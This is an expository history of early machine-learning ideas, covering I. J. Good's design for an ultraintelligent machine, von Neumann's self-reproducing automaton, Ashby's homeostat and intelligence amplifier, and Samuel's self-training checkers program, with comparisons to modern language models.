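If each of 30,000 words had its own place on a card, the card would need 30,000 places. Overlapping codes can reduce this to 600, with each word assigned a random set of 20 places. After the clerk has recorded 20 words, about half the places have holes. An unrecorded word will appear to be on the card only if all 20 of its places have holes by chance, and the probability of that is less than one in a million. Even with 30,000 words to check, fewer than three cards in a hundred will appear to contain an unrecorded word.

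Good chose 20 because the game of twenty questions is reasonably fair, which suggests that about twenty clues are enough to identify something. He called the resulting thirtieth "not much better than a guess". He also pointed out a weakness in the comparison, which is that brain activity, unlike a punched card, changes all the time.

### How one thought leads to the next

Good based his theory of recall on a revised version of Hebb's cell assembly, a group of neurons linked by experience. He assumed that a full assembly is active for about half a second, that it suppresses most other activity, and that only one can dominate the cortex at a time. A familiar word or phrase often corresponds to one assembly. Each assembly contains smaller, more densely connected groups, which he called subassemblies. When the assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for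 about ten seconds. They do not dominate the cortex, so the person is not conscious of them, but they influence which assembly fires next.

Two assemblies are associated if they share subassemblies. Suppose assemblies B and C have just fired. Good measured their combined pull on a third assembly, A, as

|A.B| + |A.C| − |A.B.C|,

where |A.B| is the total strength of the active subassemblies that A and B share, and |A.B.C| is the strength of those common to all three. He subtracted the last term because the first two both include it.

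Suppose someone has just heard "bus" and "ticket". The assembly for "fare" shares subassemblies of strength 40 with "bus" and 30 with "ticket". Subassemblies of strength 10 belong to all three, so the combined association is 40 + 30 − 10 = 60. The assembly for "road" shares 45 with "bus" and 5 with "ticket", with none common to all three, so its combined association is 50. "Fare" therefore fires next, although "road" is more strongly associated with "bus". Good added another term for how likely an assembly is to fire regardless of the words just heard.

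The theory also has to explain how a person remembers a sequence in which the same item leads to different successors. Good's example was the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. In the opening digits, 3.14159265358, the first 5 leads to 9, the second to 3 and the third to 8, so an assembly for "5" cannot determine the next digit by itself. But the digit before the 5 is different each time, and the subassemblies still active from that digit can determine which one follows. Good proposed that subassemblies last for different lengths of time, so that those still active indicate which digits' assemblies fired and how long ago. He pointed out that this could be tested by having someone recite more and more slowly. The subassemblies should fade until there are too few clues, and the speed at which recall fails would provide information about how long they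 last.

Good divided memory into five levels and admitted that the division was conjectural:

| Kind of memory | Approximate duration | What holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | half a second | The active assembly |
| Very short-term | up to 10 seconds, sometimes minutes | Active subassemblies |
| Short-term | up to a day | Neurons that earlier signals have left easier to fire |
| Medium-term | up to a month in a young adult | Synapse strengths, with little loss |
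| Long-term | up to a lifetime | Synapse strengths, with growing loss of detail |

In Good's theory, meaning is represented by active subassemblies, and two statements mean nearly the same thing if they leave similar sets of them active. He argued that storing meanings rather than wordings saves a great deal of space. If each idea has 100 possible wordings, a brain that stores every wording separately needs 100 times as many entries. Linking two ideas then takes 10,000 links instead of one, because each wording of one idea must be linked to each wording of the other.

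### Rochester's simulations

Nathaniel Rochester, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, had already tested the theory Good was revising. He and three colleagues at IBM used an IBM 704 to simulate networks based on the ideas of Hebb and Peter Milner. In *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* (Rochester, Holland and colleagues, 1956), they reported that cell assemblies formed in a network that had no organisation at the start, and that assemblies grew and broke up. They also found a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. But the assemblies did "not yet act just as the theory requires", and they proposed changing both the theory and the simulation.

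The simulations supported the first step in Good's design by showing that a simple rule can produce groups of linked neurons without anyone planning them. They did not show that such groups can represent words or that one group can recall another. They also had to be tiny, since even the largest 704 could store one weight per synapse for only about 33 neurons with a thousand synapses each. Robert Fairthorne, a British specialist in information retrieval, had warned Good that experiments on artificial networks with too few components could be very misleading, and Good included the warning in the notes to his 1962 essay.

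Milner wrote that Hebb had tried to base his theory only on known or highly probable properties of neurons, but that these soon proved inadequate and Hebb had to introduce extra mechanisms. Milner himself revised the theory by adding inhibition, which he assumed acted between neighbouring neurons.

Good added a central control, based on the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's hypothesis that an older region deep in the brain regulates the cortex. When the cortex becomes more active, this region sends more inhibition to the parts that are still inactive. When activity is low, it promotes more activity. Good preferred this to Milner's version because it allowed assemblies to take many more shapes, and a brain needs a vast number of different assemblies. He had no mathematical proof that enough of them could coexist, and called for one.

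The cell assembly remains influential. Brown (2020) suggests in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* that it may be Hebb's most important contribution, ahead of his better-known rule for synapses. It is still unsettled whether assemblies are the basis of all concepts in the brain.

### A synapse that changes by chance

Hebb's rule only strengthens connections. Good kept them from all reaching their maximum by making the changes small, random and reversible. Each artificial synapse has a limited set of possible strengths. Its strength has a small probability of rising one step if it has helped to fire or inhibit a neuron, and a small probability of falling one step if it has been idle for some time. The stronger a synapse is, the less likely it is to strengthen further and the more likely it is to weaken.

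Good gave no probabilities, but simple ones show how the rule behaves. Let the strength s run from 0 to 4. After each successful use, it rises with probability (4 − s)/1000, and after each idle interval it falls with probability s/1000. A synapse that helps in three intervals out of four then settles around strength 3, where rises and falls balance:

¾ × 1/1000 = ¼ × 3/1000.

A synapse's strength comes to roughly reflect how often it has been useful. For example, a synapse that helps in one interval out of four settles around strength 1.

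A single synapse in Good's design changes too rarely to record one event, so he relied on the enormous number of synapses in an assembly. If a million synapses of strength 0 all contribute once, about 4,000 of them become stronger, which can leave a trace of the experience while almost all of the network stays the same. He thought that if synapses changed at every use, the machine would change too quickly to be any good, unless only a very small part of it was active at a time.

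The rule uses only local information, the activity of the synapse and of the neuron it reaches, so it would be easy to build into hardware. But "successful" here means only that the synapse affected a neuron, so Good's rule, like Hebb's, does not solve the credit assignment problem.

### Teaching the machine

The synapse rule was not enough by itself, so the machine would also have to be trained with reward and punishment. Good compared this training to raising a baby. The teacher would begin with demonstrations and reinforcement, and talk to the machine later. In 1965 he added that the machine should be something of a robot, perhaps with sight, touch and artificial limbs, because a human teacher would find concrete activity easier to work with. He thought it was essential that the machine could use ordinary language well, so that the teacher could instruct it quickly and it could later instruct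 the teacher.

A human teacher cannot reward every useful step, so Good also wanted the machine to reward itself. In his 1959 lecture, he suggested that it could strengthen whatever had just happened when it found a better way to classify its experiences. One test of a better classification, which Good proposed in 1962, is whether the objects in each class also resemble each other in properties the machine did not use to sort them. If it sorts animals by shape, for example, and each group also makes its own kind of sound, the classes are probably worth keeping. Self-reward gives the machine more frequent feedback than a reward at the end of a long task. But Good did not explain how the reward would reach only the synapses that had contributed to the improvement.

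Good expected a child's language to be easier to reproduce than its earlier development. He considered a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and sounds more remarkable than anything it learns later. If that was right, he wrote, most of the struggle would be to build a machine as intelligent as an ape.

### Radio links

Wiring the enormous number of connections in a large network would be a serious problem. Good suggested giving many of the artificial neurons a microscopic radio transmitter and receiver, with a range much shorter than the width of the machine. Two nearby neurons would be connected if one transmitted on a frequency close to one the other received. The accuracy of the tuning would represent the strength of the connection, and positive reinforcement would improve the tuning.

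This would let learning create a new connection without changing the wiring. The short range would allow neurons in different parts of the machine to use the same frequency without interfering. But each receiver would need many filters to separate the signals from its neighbours. A neuron with as many connections as one in the cortex would need thousands of filters. The scheme therefore replaces a wiring problem with the problem of making very small, cheap and adjustable filters, and Good left the electronics to others.

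### Rare events and combinations of clues

The machine would also have to judge probabilities, which Good, as a statistician, regarded as one of the main difficulties. Suppose that a word is the right one to recall in one case out of 1,000. One clue makes it 10 times more likely, and another makes it 20 times more likely. If the clues provide independent information, the machine can multiply these numbers to get a probability of 200/1,000, or one in five. Taking logarithms lets it add instead of multiply, which suits a neuron that sums its inputs.

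Real clues often overlap. If the second clue nearly always accompanies the first, it adds little, and the calculation greatly overstates the probability. To correct for this, the machine has to learn how combinations of words affect the probability. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 4.5 trillion possible groups of three, and far more groups of four. Good called the effects of such combinations higher-order interactions, and thought that estimating even the third-order ones from counts would take an enormous amount of work.

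Good hoped that the brain stores these interactions automatically in the subassemblies that several assemblies share. If each assembly is a random thirtieth of a cortex of five billion neurons, six assemblies share about seven neurons, and seven usually share none. The brain could therefore represent interactions among about six new items at most. He did not consider this a serious limitation, because statisticians can usually ignore high-order interactions.

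The other difficulty is that most combinations never occur in any sample. If "ferry" and "fare" never appear together, simple counts would imply that they never go together. A person can see that they do, because "bus" and "fare" go together and a ferry resembles a bus in relevant ways. Good wanted the machine to do the same by finding clumps of words that occur with similar words. In his network, a word's assembly would slightly excite the assemblies most closely associated with it. When the members of a clump were often excited together, a new assembly might form to represent the whole clump, perhaps corresponding to a word such as "vehicle". Good called ensuring that this would happen one of the most vital problems of the design.

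He also described how a conventional computer could approach the problem. It would count how often each index term occurs in each document, take the logarithms of the counts, and use a standard matrix calculation to assign a list of numbers to every term and every document. The correlation between a term's list and a document's list would measure how relevant the term was to the document. Good expected this to require an exceedingly large amount of calculation.

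### The cost and the expected return

Good estimated that simulating all of a person's neurons would cost about $100 billion, at ten dollars for each of roughly ten billion artificial neurons. In 1959 he had suggested $100 million for a machine good enough to start designing its successors. He believed that money could partly replace ingenuity, so that a careless machine with 10¹³ components might be as good as a well-designed one with 10⁹. At ten dollars a component, the careless machine would cost $100 trillion and the well-designed one $10 billion.

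Nobody knew what a good design was, and Good could only guess which features of the cortex mattered and which were biological accidents. He wondered, for example, whether its thinness was important. If the question could not be settled mathematically, he suggested, someone might have to experiment with a network 50 neurons deep and 10,000 by 10,000 across, which would have five billion neurons, as many as the cortex. He expected smaller trials to come first, but warned that without better theory the amount of experimentation might be prohibitive.

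To judge whether the expense was worthwhile, he measured money in units of the economist John Maynard Keynes. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated Keynes's value to the world as at least £100,000 million, so one "keynes" was £10¹¹. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a megakeynes, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, a millikeynes, to build it. In pounds, the figures are:

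- Possible gain: 10⁶ × £10¹¹ = £10¹⁷
- Likely budget: 10⁻³ × £10¹¹ = £10⁸, or £100 million

The project breaks even if its probability of success, p, satisfies p × 10¹⁷ = 10⁸, or p = 10⁻⁹. On these figures, spending a millikeynes is worthwhile if it has at least one chance in a billion of producing the machine.

But the same budget was far too small for his design. At the time, £100 million was worth $280 million, which would buy 28 million neurons at ten dollars each, or about 0.3 per cent of the number he wanted. Good remarked that even this amount might be hard to obtain "without first building the machine!" He hoped that the achievements of people working closely with computers would persuade donors to give more by about 1980.

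The calculation is also a poor guide to whether anyone should build the machine. The prize is so large that almost any chance of success justifies almost any cost. Good wrote that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain, since it might make the human race redundant. If a bad outcome would do as much harm as a good one would do good, the expected value depends on the difference between their probabilities. A difference of one in a million changes it by one keynes, a thousand times the budget. Good had no estimate of either probability that was nearly that precise.

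### Good's design and present language models

The large language models of 2025 and 2026 resemble Good's machine in several ways. They are very large artificial neural networks that process ordinary language, and their designers do not write out the meaning of each word. A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each number helps represent many tokens. Words that appear in similar contexts acquire similar lists. A model can therefore connect "ferry" with "fare" through "bus", much as Good wanted, and assign a sensible probability to a sentence that nobody has written before.

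A language model learns very differently from Good's machine. It first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Backpropagation corrects its weights based on errors at the network's output, while Good's synapses respond only to local activity. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so the model receives a detailed correction at almost every token without a teacher to reward it. Reinforcement, which Good had expected to be central from the beginning, usually comes later, when developers reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check.

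Good's distinction between lasting synapse strengths and temporary activity closely resembles the distinction in a language model between its weights and the temporary values it calculates for each earlier token in a conversation. In both systems, recent words influence the next one through the temporary part. But Good expected the activity in his network to fade after about twenty assemblies, whereas current models can use many thousands of earlier tokens. His synapses would also have kept learning throughout the machine's working life, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed during use.

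Good was right that parallel hardware would be necessary in practice, although it does not take the form he imagined. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, each of which performs many calculations at the same time. The chips store the weights in memory as numbers and use the same arithmetic circuits for one group of neurons after another, so a neuron does not need its own device and a new connection does not need a wire or radio link. Sharing circuits also weakens his objection to idle components. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which reduces the calculation needed while the circuits remain busy.

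Language models also reversed the order of development Good expected, becoming fluent by learning from text without first acquiring an ape's ability to perceive and handle objects.

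## Von Neumann and Ashby on machines that exceed their makers, 1948–1956

Good expected people to build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and that machine to design a better one. A common objection to both steps is that a machine cannot be better than its designer. Von Neumann and Ashby had both replied to this objection before Good drafted his design.

The mathematician John von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a talk he gave in Pasadena in September 1948, treated the objection that a machine cannot exceed its maker as a question of construction. If machine A can build machine B, A must in some way contain a complete description of B, as well as the equipment to read the description and carry it out. A therefore seems more complicated than B, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*,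 treated the objection as a question of skill. A machine can select only what its designer made it to select, so it seems it can do no more than its designer can.

Von Neumann pointed out that living things contradict the first argument. Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simpler ones. But nobody understood organisms well enough to explain how, so he designed a machine on paper that could do the same.

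### A machine that builds a copy of itself

Von Neumann imagined large numbers of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds, floating in a reservoir. He described eight kinds to a group of friends in June 1948. Three compute the functions "either", "both" and "first but not second", as threshold units can, and a fourth produces signals. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when it receives a signal, a device that welds connections and a device that cuts them. He ignored the need for fuel but planned to deal with it later.

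His machine has four components:

- The constructor, A, builds any machine from the floating parts if it has a description of that machine.
- The copier, B, makes a copy of any description.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on and off at the right times.
- The description is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape and records how to build A, B and C.

It reproduces in three steps:

1. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a new A, B and C.
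2. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second copy of the description.
3. The controller inserts this copy into the new machine and releases it.

Von Neumann's design used the machine's description of itself in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore has to cover only A, B and C, not itself, which avoids an infinite regress of descriptions. He saw no vicious circle in this, because one can design A, B and C completely before writing their description, and attaching the description does not change them.

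If A, B and C have a million parts in total and their description takes another five million, the parent and its offspring each have six million parts. Without the copier, the offspring would have only a million parts and no description, so it could not build anything. The objection is therefore right about the constructor alone. Von Neumann agreed that a constructor can build something larger than itself only if it receives a description that is probably larger still.

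### How a changed description changes the offspring

The description can also cover an extra device, F, such as a calculator. Suppose F has 1,000 parts and its description takes another 5,000. A parent that carries the longer description but has no calculator has 6,005,000 parts. Its offspring has the same parts plus a calculator, for a total of 6,006,000. The growth stops there, because the next generation is the same size. Someone also had to supply the description of the calculator.

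Von Neumann then considered what happens if a part of the machine changes at random. The result depends on where the change occurs:

| Part that changes | Effect on the offspring | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C itself | The parent usually fails to reproduce properly | Usually none |
| F itself | None, because the description is still correct | Normal |
| The description of A, B or C | An altered A, B or C | Usually none |
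| The description of F | A different device, F′, in place of F | All have F′ |

Offspring inherit changes in the description because the copier duplicates whatever is there, including mistakes. Von Neumann compared the description to genes and the changes to mutations, which would act "lethally as a rule". But if the change is in the description of the device F, the machine can still reproduce, and its descendants have a different device, which may be better or worse.

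This answers the claim that a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. Ren and colleagues also see a forerunner of self-modification in von Neumann's separation of the constructor from a description that can vary, since a machine that edited the description could produce a different successor. But no part of von Neumann's machine edits the description for a purpose or tests whether an offspring is an improvement. The machine has inheritance and random variation, and any selection has to come from its surroundings.

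### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even build something more complex. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he said that this growth in complexity could become explosive if properly arranged. Turing used a similar image in 1950 when he compared minds to an atomic pile.

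By "complication" von Neumann meant how difficult an object's operations are, rather than how intricate its structure is, but he did not know how to measure this. He thought the claim would probably hold even if complication were measured by counting parts, and guessed that the minimum would be in the millions, though he admitted he had no good estimate. He expected a proper definition to come only after people had studied examples in detail, as had happened with energy and entropy in physics.

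Any such number also depends on what counts as a part. If each part could do most of what an organism does, a very small machine could reproduce. Von Neumann knew this and said only common sense could settle which parts were reasonable. Under a loose definition, even a growing crystal reproduces, so he suggested that true self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations.

Von Neumann's design shows that a machine need not build only simpler machines, which supports his claim about machines above a critical level of complexity. He did not prove that machines below that level can build only simpler ones, and wrote only that complexity "on its lower levels is probably degenerative". A machine above the level can still reproduce forever without improving, and a more complex descendant may be worse at everything useful.

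By von Neumann's count, the computers of 1948 had at most tens of thousands of elements, far fewer than the millions he guessed were necessary. Building larger machines would also require a different approach to errors. He considered a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second, in which any error spoils the result. To run for seven hours without an error, its tubes would have to fail less than about once in 10¹³ operations, and he did not think they were that reliable. A computer with a million such tubes would make errors 200 times as often. He noted that organisms keep working despite errors by isolating faulty regions and routing around them, and he thought this required parts with considerable independence.

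In 1952 and 1953 von Neumann worked on a more rigorous version in which every machine is a pattern on an endless grid of identical cells, each with 29 possible states. The main questions he listed included evolution from simpler to more complicated machines and from less to more efficient ones, but he wrote that the meaning of "efficiency" had to be clarified first. He left the work unfinished when he died in 1957. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, university lecture notes, describes the grid version, which Arthur Burks published in 1966.

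### The homeostat

Ashby's reply concerns selection, which von Neumann's design leaves out. His first example was the homeostat, which Rosenblatt credited with "spontaneous improvement". It consists of four boxes of electrical components, with each box influencing the others, and four needles that show its state. Ashby wanted all four needles to stay steady at the centre.

If someone disturbs the settings or the connections so that the needles no longer hold steady at the centre, the machine starts changing its settings, taking each new combination from a table of random numbers. It stops when it reaches a combination that holds the needles steady at the centre again. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations without working out which would succeed after any particular disturbance. If one in a hundred would succeed, the machine would need about a hundred trials on average.

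The homeostat finds a solution that its designer did not foresee. This is still parameter adjustment, because the machine changes neither the condition it has to meet nor how it searches.

### Whether a chess machine can outplay its designer

Ashby generalised the argument in *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* (1952). He asked whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. A traditional argument for the existence of God assumes that it cannot.

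Ashby answered that a machine can exceed its designer if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. According to Roger Conant, who edited a collection of Ashby's papers in 1981, the machine's true designer is then the human designer together with the environment that sends it information. In chess, that information can come from the results of games. Each result provides at most about 1.6 bits, so a machine that plays 1,000 games can receive up to about 1,600 bits that its designer never had.

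This removes the objection in principle, since a machine's ability no longer has to come from its designer alone. The machine still needs a way to use results to improve its play. The index to Ashby's notebooks at ashby.info includes a 1952 entry warning that eliminating wrong moves in chess may eliminate too much. For example, a program that rejects every move that loses a queen will never find a winning queen sacrifice. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a later, practical example of a machine that could beat its author.

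### Amplifying selection

In 1956 Ashby extended the idea from games to problems too hard for any person. He observed that almost nobody had an IQ above 150, and that breeding or searching for geniuses would achieve little. Engineers had overcome the limits of human muscle by using other sources of power. A worker with 1,000 horsepower has about 10,000 times the power of his own muscles, and Ashby suggested that a similar amplifier for intelligence would give its user an IQ of a million. That figure has no clear meaning, because an IQ ranks a person within a population rather than measuring an amount of intelligence, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

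Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many possible ones. The difficult part is recognising the right answer, since possible answers are easy to produce. For example, the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³. He calculated that the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a binary code, spell out this equation more than 100,000 times a second.

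A person can amplify selection by choosing the thing that will do the selecting. In Ashby's example, someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to call Green, which is a one-bit choice. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, so the one-bit choice leads to a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The extra selection comes from the earlier work of compiling and alphabetizing the directory, without which the secretary could not find the number quickly.

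For an economic problem, the user would specify only the desired result. Ashby suggested fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The machine would keep making random changes to the economy, or to a model of it, until all three conditions held, just as the homeostat makes random changes until its needles stay within limits. He proved that if the whole system settles permanently, it must settle in a state that meets the conditions, because the machine keeps disturbing the system in every other state. But the theorem does not guarantee that the system will ever settle.

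### The number of candidates

Ashby recognised that the time required could make the method useless. If a solution has n components and each can take k values, there are kⁿ combinations. If the machine can find the right value of each component separately, it needs at most kn trials. With ten values for each component, the difference grows quickly:

| Components | Combinations | Time to try them all at a million a second | Trials if each component can be tested separately |
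|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10³ | a thousandth of a second | 30 |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 1 second | 60 |
| 12 | 10¹² | 12 days | 120 |
| 18 | 10¹⁸ | 32,000 years | 180 |

Faster hardware helps little. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only three more components in the same time. Ashby's example had 1,000 components with 100 values each. Trying every combination would take unimaginably long even at a million trials per microsecond, whereas testing the components separately at one trial per second would take a little over a day.

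He also estimated the work needed to examine two moves by each side in chess, assuming ten pieces a side and six moves for each piece. He got 6⁴⁰ possibilities, which would take hundreds of millions of billions of years to examine at a million a second. This is far too high because he let all ten pieces move on every turn. Only one piece moves at a time, which gives about 60 choices per turn and 60⁴ possibilities, or 13 million, which would take 13 seconds. The growth is still exponential, and looking ten moves ahead for each side would give about 4 × 10³⁵ possibilities.

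Ashby hoped that real problems would rarely require a complete search. A machine can test candidate solutions in a fast model instead of the real world, and can use earlier knowledge to rule out many of them. If a small change to a candidate usually makes only a small difference to the result, the machine can also improve it in small steps. At best, each test rules out half of the remaining candidates, so 60 yes-or-no answers are enough to find one among 10¹⁸.

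All these savings depend on how much information the test gives. If a combination lock opens only when every digit is right, a wrong combination doesn't show which digits to change, so the only way to open the lock is to try combinations until one works. If the lock clicks at each correct digit, anyone can find the combination quickly, one digit at a time. Ashby thought that economic systems often consist of partly independent parts, which would make it easier to search one part at a time, but he admitted that nobody had studied the question adequately. Wages, prices and employment affect one another, so an economy may often behave more like the lock that doesn't click.

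The test must also distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Ashby's machine would accept any arrangement that met his three conditions, including one that reduced crime by keeping everyone indoors. The user has to specify every important requirement in advance or be able to recognise a bad solution. The method is therefore most convincing for problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find.

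Ashby showed that a machine can solve problems its designer cannot, but the amplifier he described does not improve itself. It searches for solutions using a fixed test and procedure. To design a better amplifier by the same method, it would have to search among possible amplifiers and test which one solves problems best. Each trial would require the candidate to run its own search, so finding a successor would take many times as long as the searches it was meant to speed up.

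## Samuel's checkers program, 1959–1967

Ashby had argued that a machine could outplay its designer at chess if it used information from its own games. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that did this at checkers. His first checkers program ran on the IBM 701 in 1952. By 1955 he had a version that learned, which he demonstrated on television in February 1956. In July 1959, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer needed only 8 or 10 hours of play to become better than the person who had programmed it.

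Samuel chose to write a highly organised program that could learn only certain things, rather than use a neural network. He thought rewarding and punishing a randomly connected network should eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks people could build or simulate were far smaller than those of animals. A programmer would have to rewrite the organised program for every new task, but the computers of the time could run it.

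Checkers has simple rules and a large literature of expert play, yet nobody knew a method that guaranteed a win or a draw. Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. At three billion choices a second, the search would take 10²¹ centuries.

### How the program chose a move

The program, which now ran on an IBM 704, usually took about 30 seconds to choose a move. It worked out its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. If a capture was pending, it looked further, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading. It stopped at 20 moves because it ran out of memory.

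The program then scored the positions it had reached:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is the machine's advantage over its opponent in one feature of the position, such as the number of squares its pieces can move to, and each w is that feature's weight. The most important feature was the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men.

The program chose its move by assuming that the opponent would make the reply that gave the program the lowest score. Suppose the program has two moves. The opponent's replies to the first lead to scores of +10 and −4, and the replies to the second lead to +3 and +2. The opponent would answer the first move with the reply worth −4 and the second with the reply worth +2, so the second move is better, even though the first could lead to the highest score. The program worked backwards in this way from the furthest positions to the present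 one, which then received the score at the end of the most likely line of play, called the "backed-up" score.

Samuel set the weight on the piece advantage himself, and learning could not change it. If he had given it the opposite sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and learning would have improved its play at that game.

### Storing positions

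In the simplest form of learning, the program saved positions from actual games together with their backed-up scores. If it later reached a saved position at the end of a three-move search, it used the stored score. Because that score already came from a three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could save the new score too, and look further ahead in later games.

Early versions of this scheme failed because the scoring did not favor moves that finished the game. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win. Once the program had stored these positions as wins, all its moves scored equally well, and it could keep moving without ever forcing the win. Samuel fixed this by shrinking the score slightly for every move between a position and the expected result. The program then chose quick wins over slow ones and, when it was losing, slow defeats over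 quick ones.

To save space, the program also deleted any stored position whose age reached a set limit. A position's age rose at regular intervals and halved whenever the program used the position.

The program played against itself and many people and followed published games, and stored about 53,000 positions on tape, which took up about 200,000 words. It played very good openings and recognised most winning and losing endings many moves in advance. Its middle game had hardly improved, because middle-game positions vary so much that it seldom met a stored one. Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average novice". He estimated that improving the middle game significantly would require at least 20 times as many positions, or about four million words, but he thought the 704 could search effectively through only about one million.

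### Adjusting the weights

Samuel's second method changed the weights in the scoring formula, so what the program learned from one position affected how it scored others. Storing these generalisations takes much less space than storing positions.

To improve its scoring formula, the program needed a way to check whether a score was right, but the only measure it had was that same formula. Samuel used look-ahead to get around this. The further a program looks ahead, the less its choice of move depends on a good formula, since even a crude one will reflect the loss of a piece. He therefore tried to make the score of a position agree with the backed-up score the program later found by looking ahead. If the formula could do this perfectly, he wrote, it would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

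After each move, the program saved the score of the position. At its next turn it subtracted the saved score from the new backed-up score, and Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the earlier score had been too low, and the features that had raised it probably deserved more weight. If delta was negative, those features probably deserved less weight and the ones that had lowered the score deserved more.

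The program made these changes indirectly. For each feature it kept a correlation between −1 and +1, which recorded how often the feature's contribution to the score had the same sign as delta. Each new delta moved the correlation 1/N of the way towards +1 if the signs agreed and towards −1 if they differed. N rose in steps from 16 to 256 as a feature was used more, so its correlation changed more slowly. The feature with the highest correlation received the maximum weight. Another feature received half the maximum if the highest correlation was between one and two times its own, a quarter if it was between two and three times its own, and so on.

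The following example uses invented numbers. The two sides have equal pieces, the maximum weight is 16 and N is 16. Before the adjustment, the position scores 16 × 1 + 4 × (−2) + 4 × 1 = 12. At the next turn, the backed-up score is 3, so delta is −9.

| Feature | Value | Correlation before | Weight before | Correlation after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | +1 | 0.40 | 16 | 0.31 | 16 |
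| Centre control | −2 | 0.19 | 4 | 0.24 | 8 |
| Back-row control | +1 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.09 | 2 |

Only centre control had lowered the score, so only its correlation rises. Centre control's correlation was less than half of mobility's and is now more than half, so its weight doubles. The weight of back-row control halves. Mobility had raised the score too much, but it keeps its weight because its correlation is still the highest. The same position now scores 16 − 16 + 2 = 2, close to the 3 that the look-ahead had found.

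The size of delta mattered little. The program ignored a delta smaller than the average weight, which is 8 in the example. It doubled the change in the correlations if the number of pieces had changed, and quadrupled it if a win or loss had become almost certain.

This method eased the credit assignment problem that Minsky described two years later, because the program could adjust its weights without waiting for the result of a game. Samuel's games averaged 68 moves, about 20 of which led to a change in the weights.

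Samuel pointed out that the program could make its scores agree perfectly without playing well, by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The fixed weight on the piece advantage prevented this by tying the score to something that matters in the game.

### Playing against itself

Samuel first had the program learn while playing both sides, with little success. He then divided it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights before the next game.

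If Alpha lost, it received a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel compared learning to a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks. A program on a lesser peak cannot improve by small steps, so he used this large change to move it off the peak and let it climb again.

In the first test, Alpha started with 16 arbitrarily chosen features of equal weight and played 28 games. It played extremely poorly in the first seven. Some fairly good amateurs who played it during the third set of seven found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. Five of the losses came in the last seven games, when Beta was using the weights with which Alpha had been winning. Because Beta kept improving, Alpha's record against it is a poor measure of Alpha's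 strength. Samuel also tested the program against people and the recorded moves of masters.

The program that adjusted its weights soon played a good middle game, but its openings were weak and unconventional. After 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a corner, though the program that stored positions could do so.

### Unstable learning

Samuel had already corrected two sources of instability before the first test:

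- A score and the later score it was compared with came from different weights, since the program had changed them in between. The weights then oscillated, like an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback. The program therefore had to rescore each position after every change.
- A new feature had a correlation of +1 or −1 after a single move, which could send it straight to the top. Samuel made the program treat each new feature as if it had already been in use for some time with a correlation of zero.

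The learning was still erratic. During the first test, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel then corrected two faults in how the program used delta:

- A positive delta often meant only that the opponent had blundered. Samuel restricted the changes that followed a positive delta.
- Credit went to the position just before a spectacular move, when an earlier, quieter move had made it possible. Samuel let the program compare scores over a longer series of moves, until the difference was large enough to count. He admitted that this could give credit to a position that was too early instead.

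After these and other changes, Samuel began a second series of games. Alpha won 18 of the first 28, lost four and drew six. The learning was much steadier, though perhaps slower at the start. The two series are not strictly comparable, because Alpha now needed a majority of wins before Beta copied its weights, and a programming error stopped the copying for part of the second series. Samuel did not claim to have shown that the learning was completely stable or that it would find the best weights.

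### Features the program could not invent

The program could also change which features it used. Samuel listed 38, in addition to the piece advantage, with 16 in the formula and 22 in reserve at any time. After each move the program put a mark against the active feature with the lowest correlation. A feature that collected eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it. These replacements happened every eight moves on average, so a rejected feature got another chance after about 176 moves. Samuel later slowed them to one every 32 moves, because new features were taking over on too little evidence.

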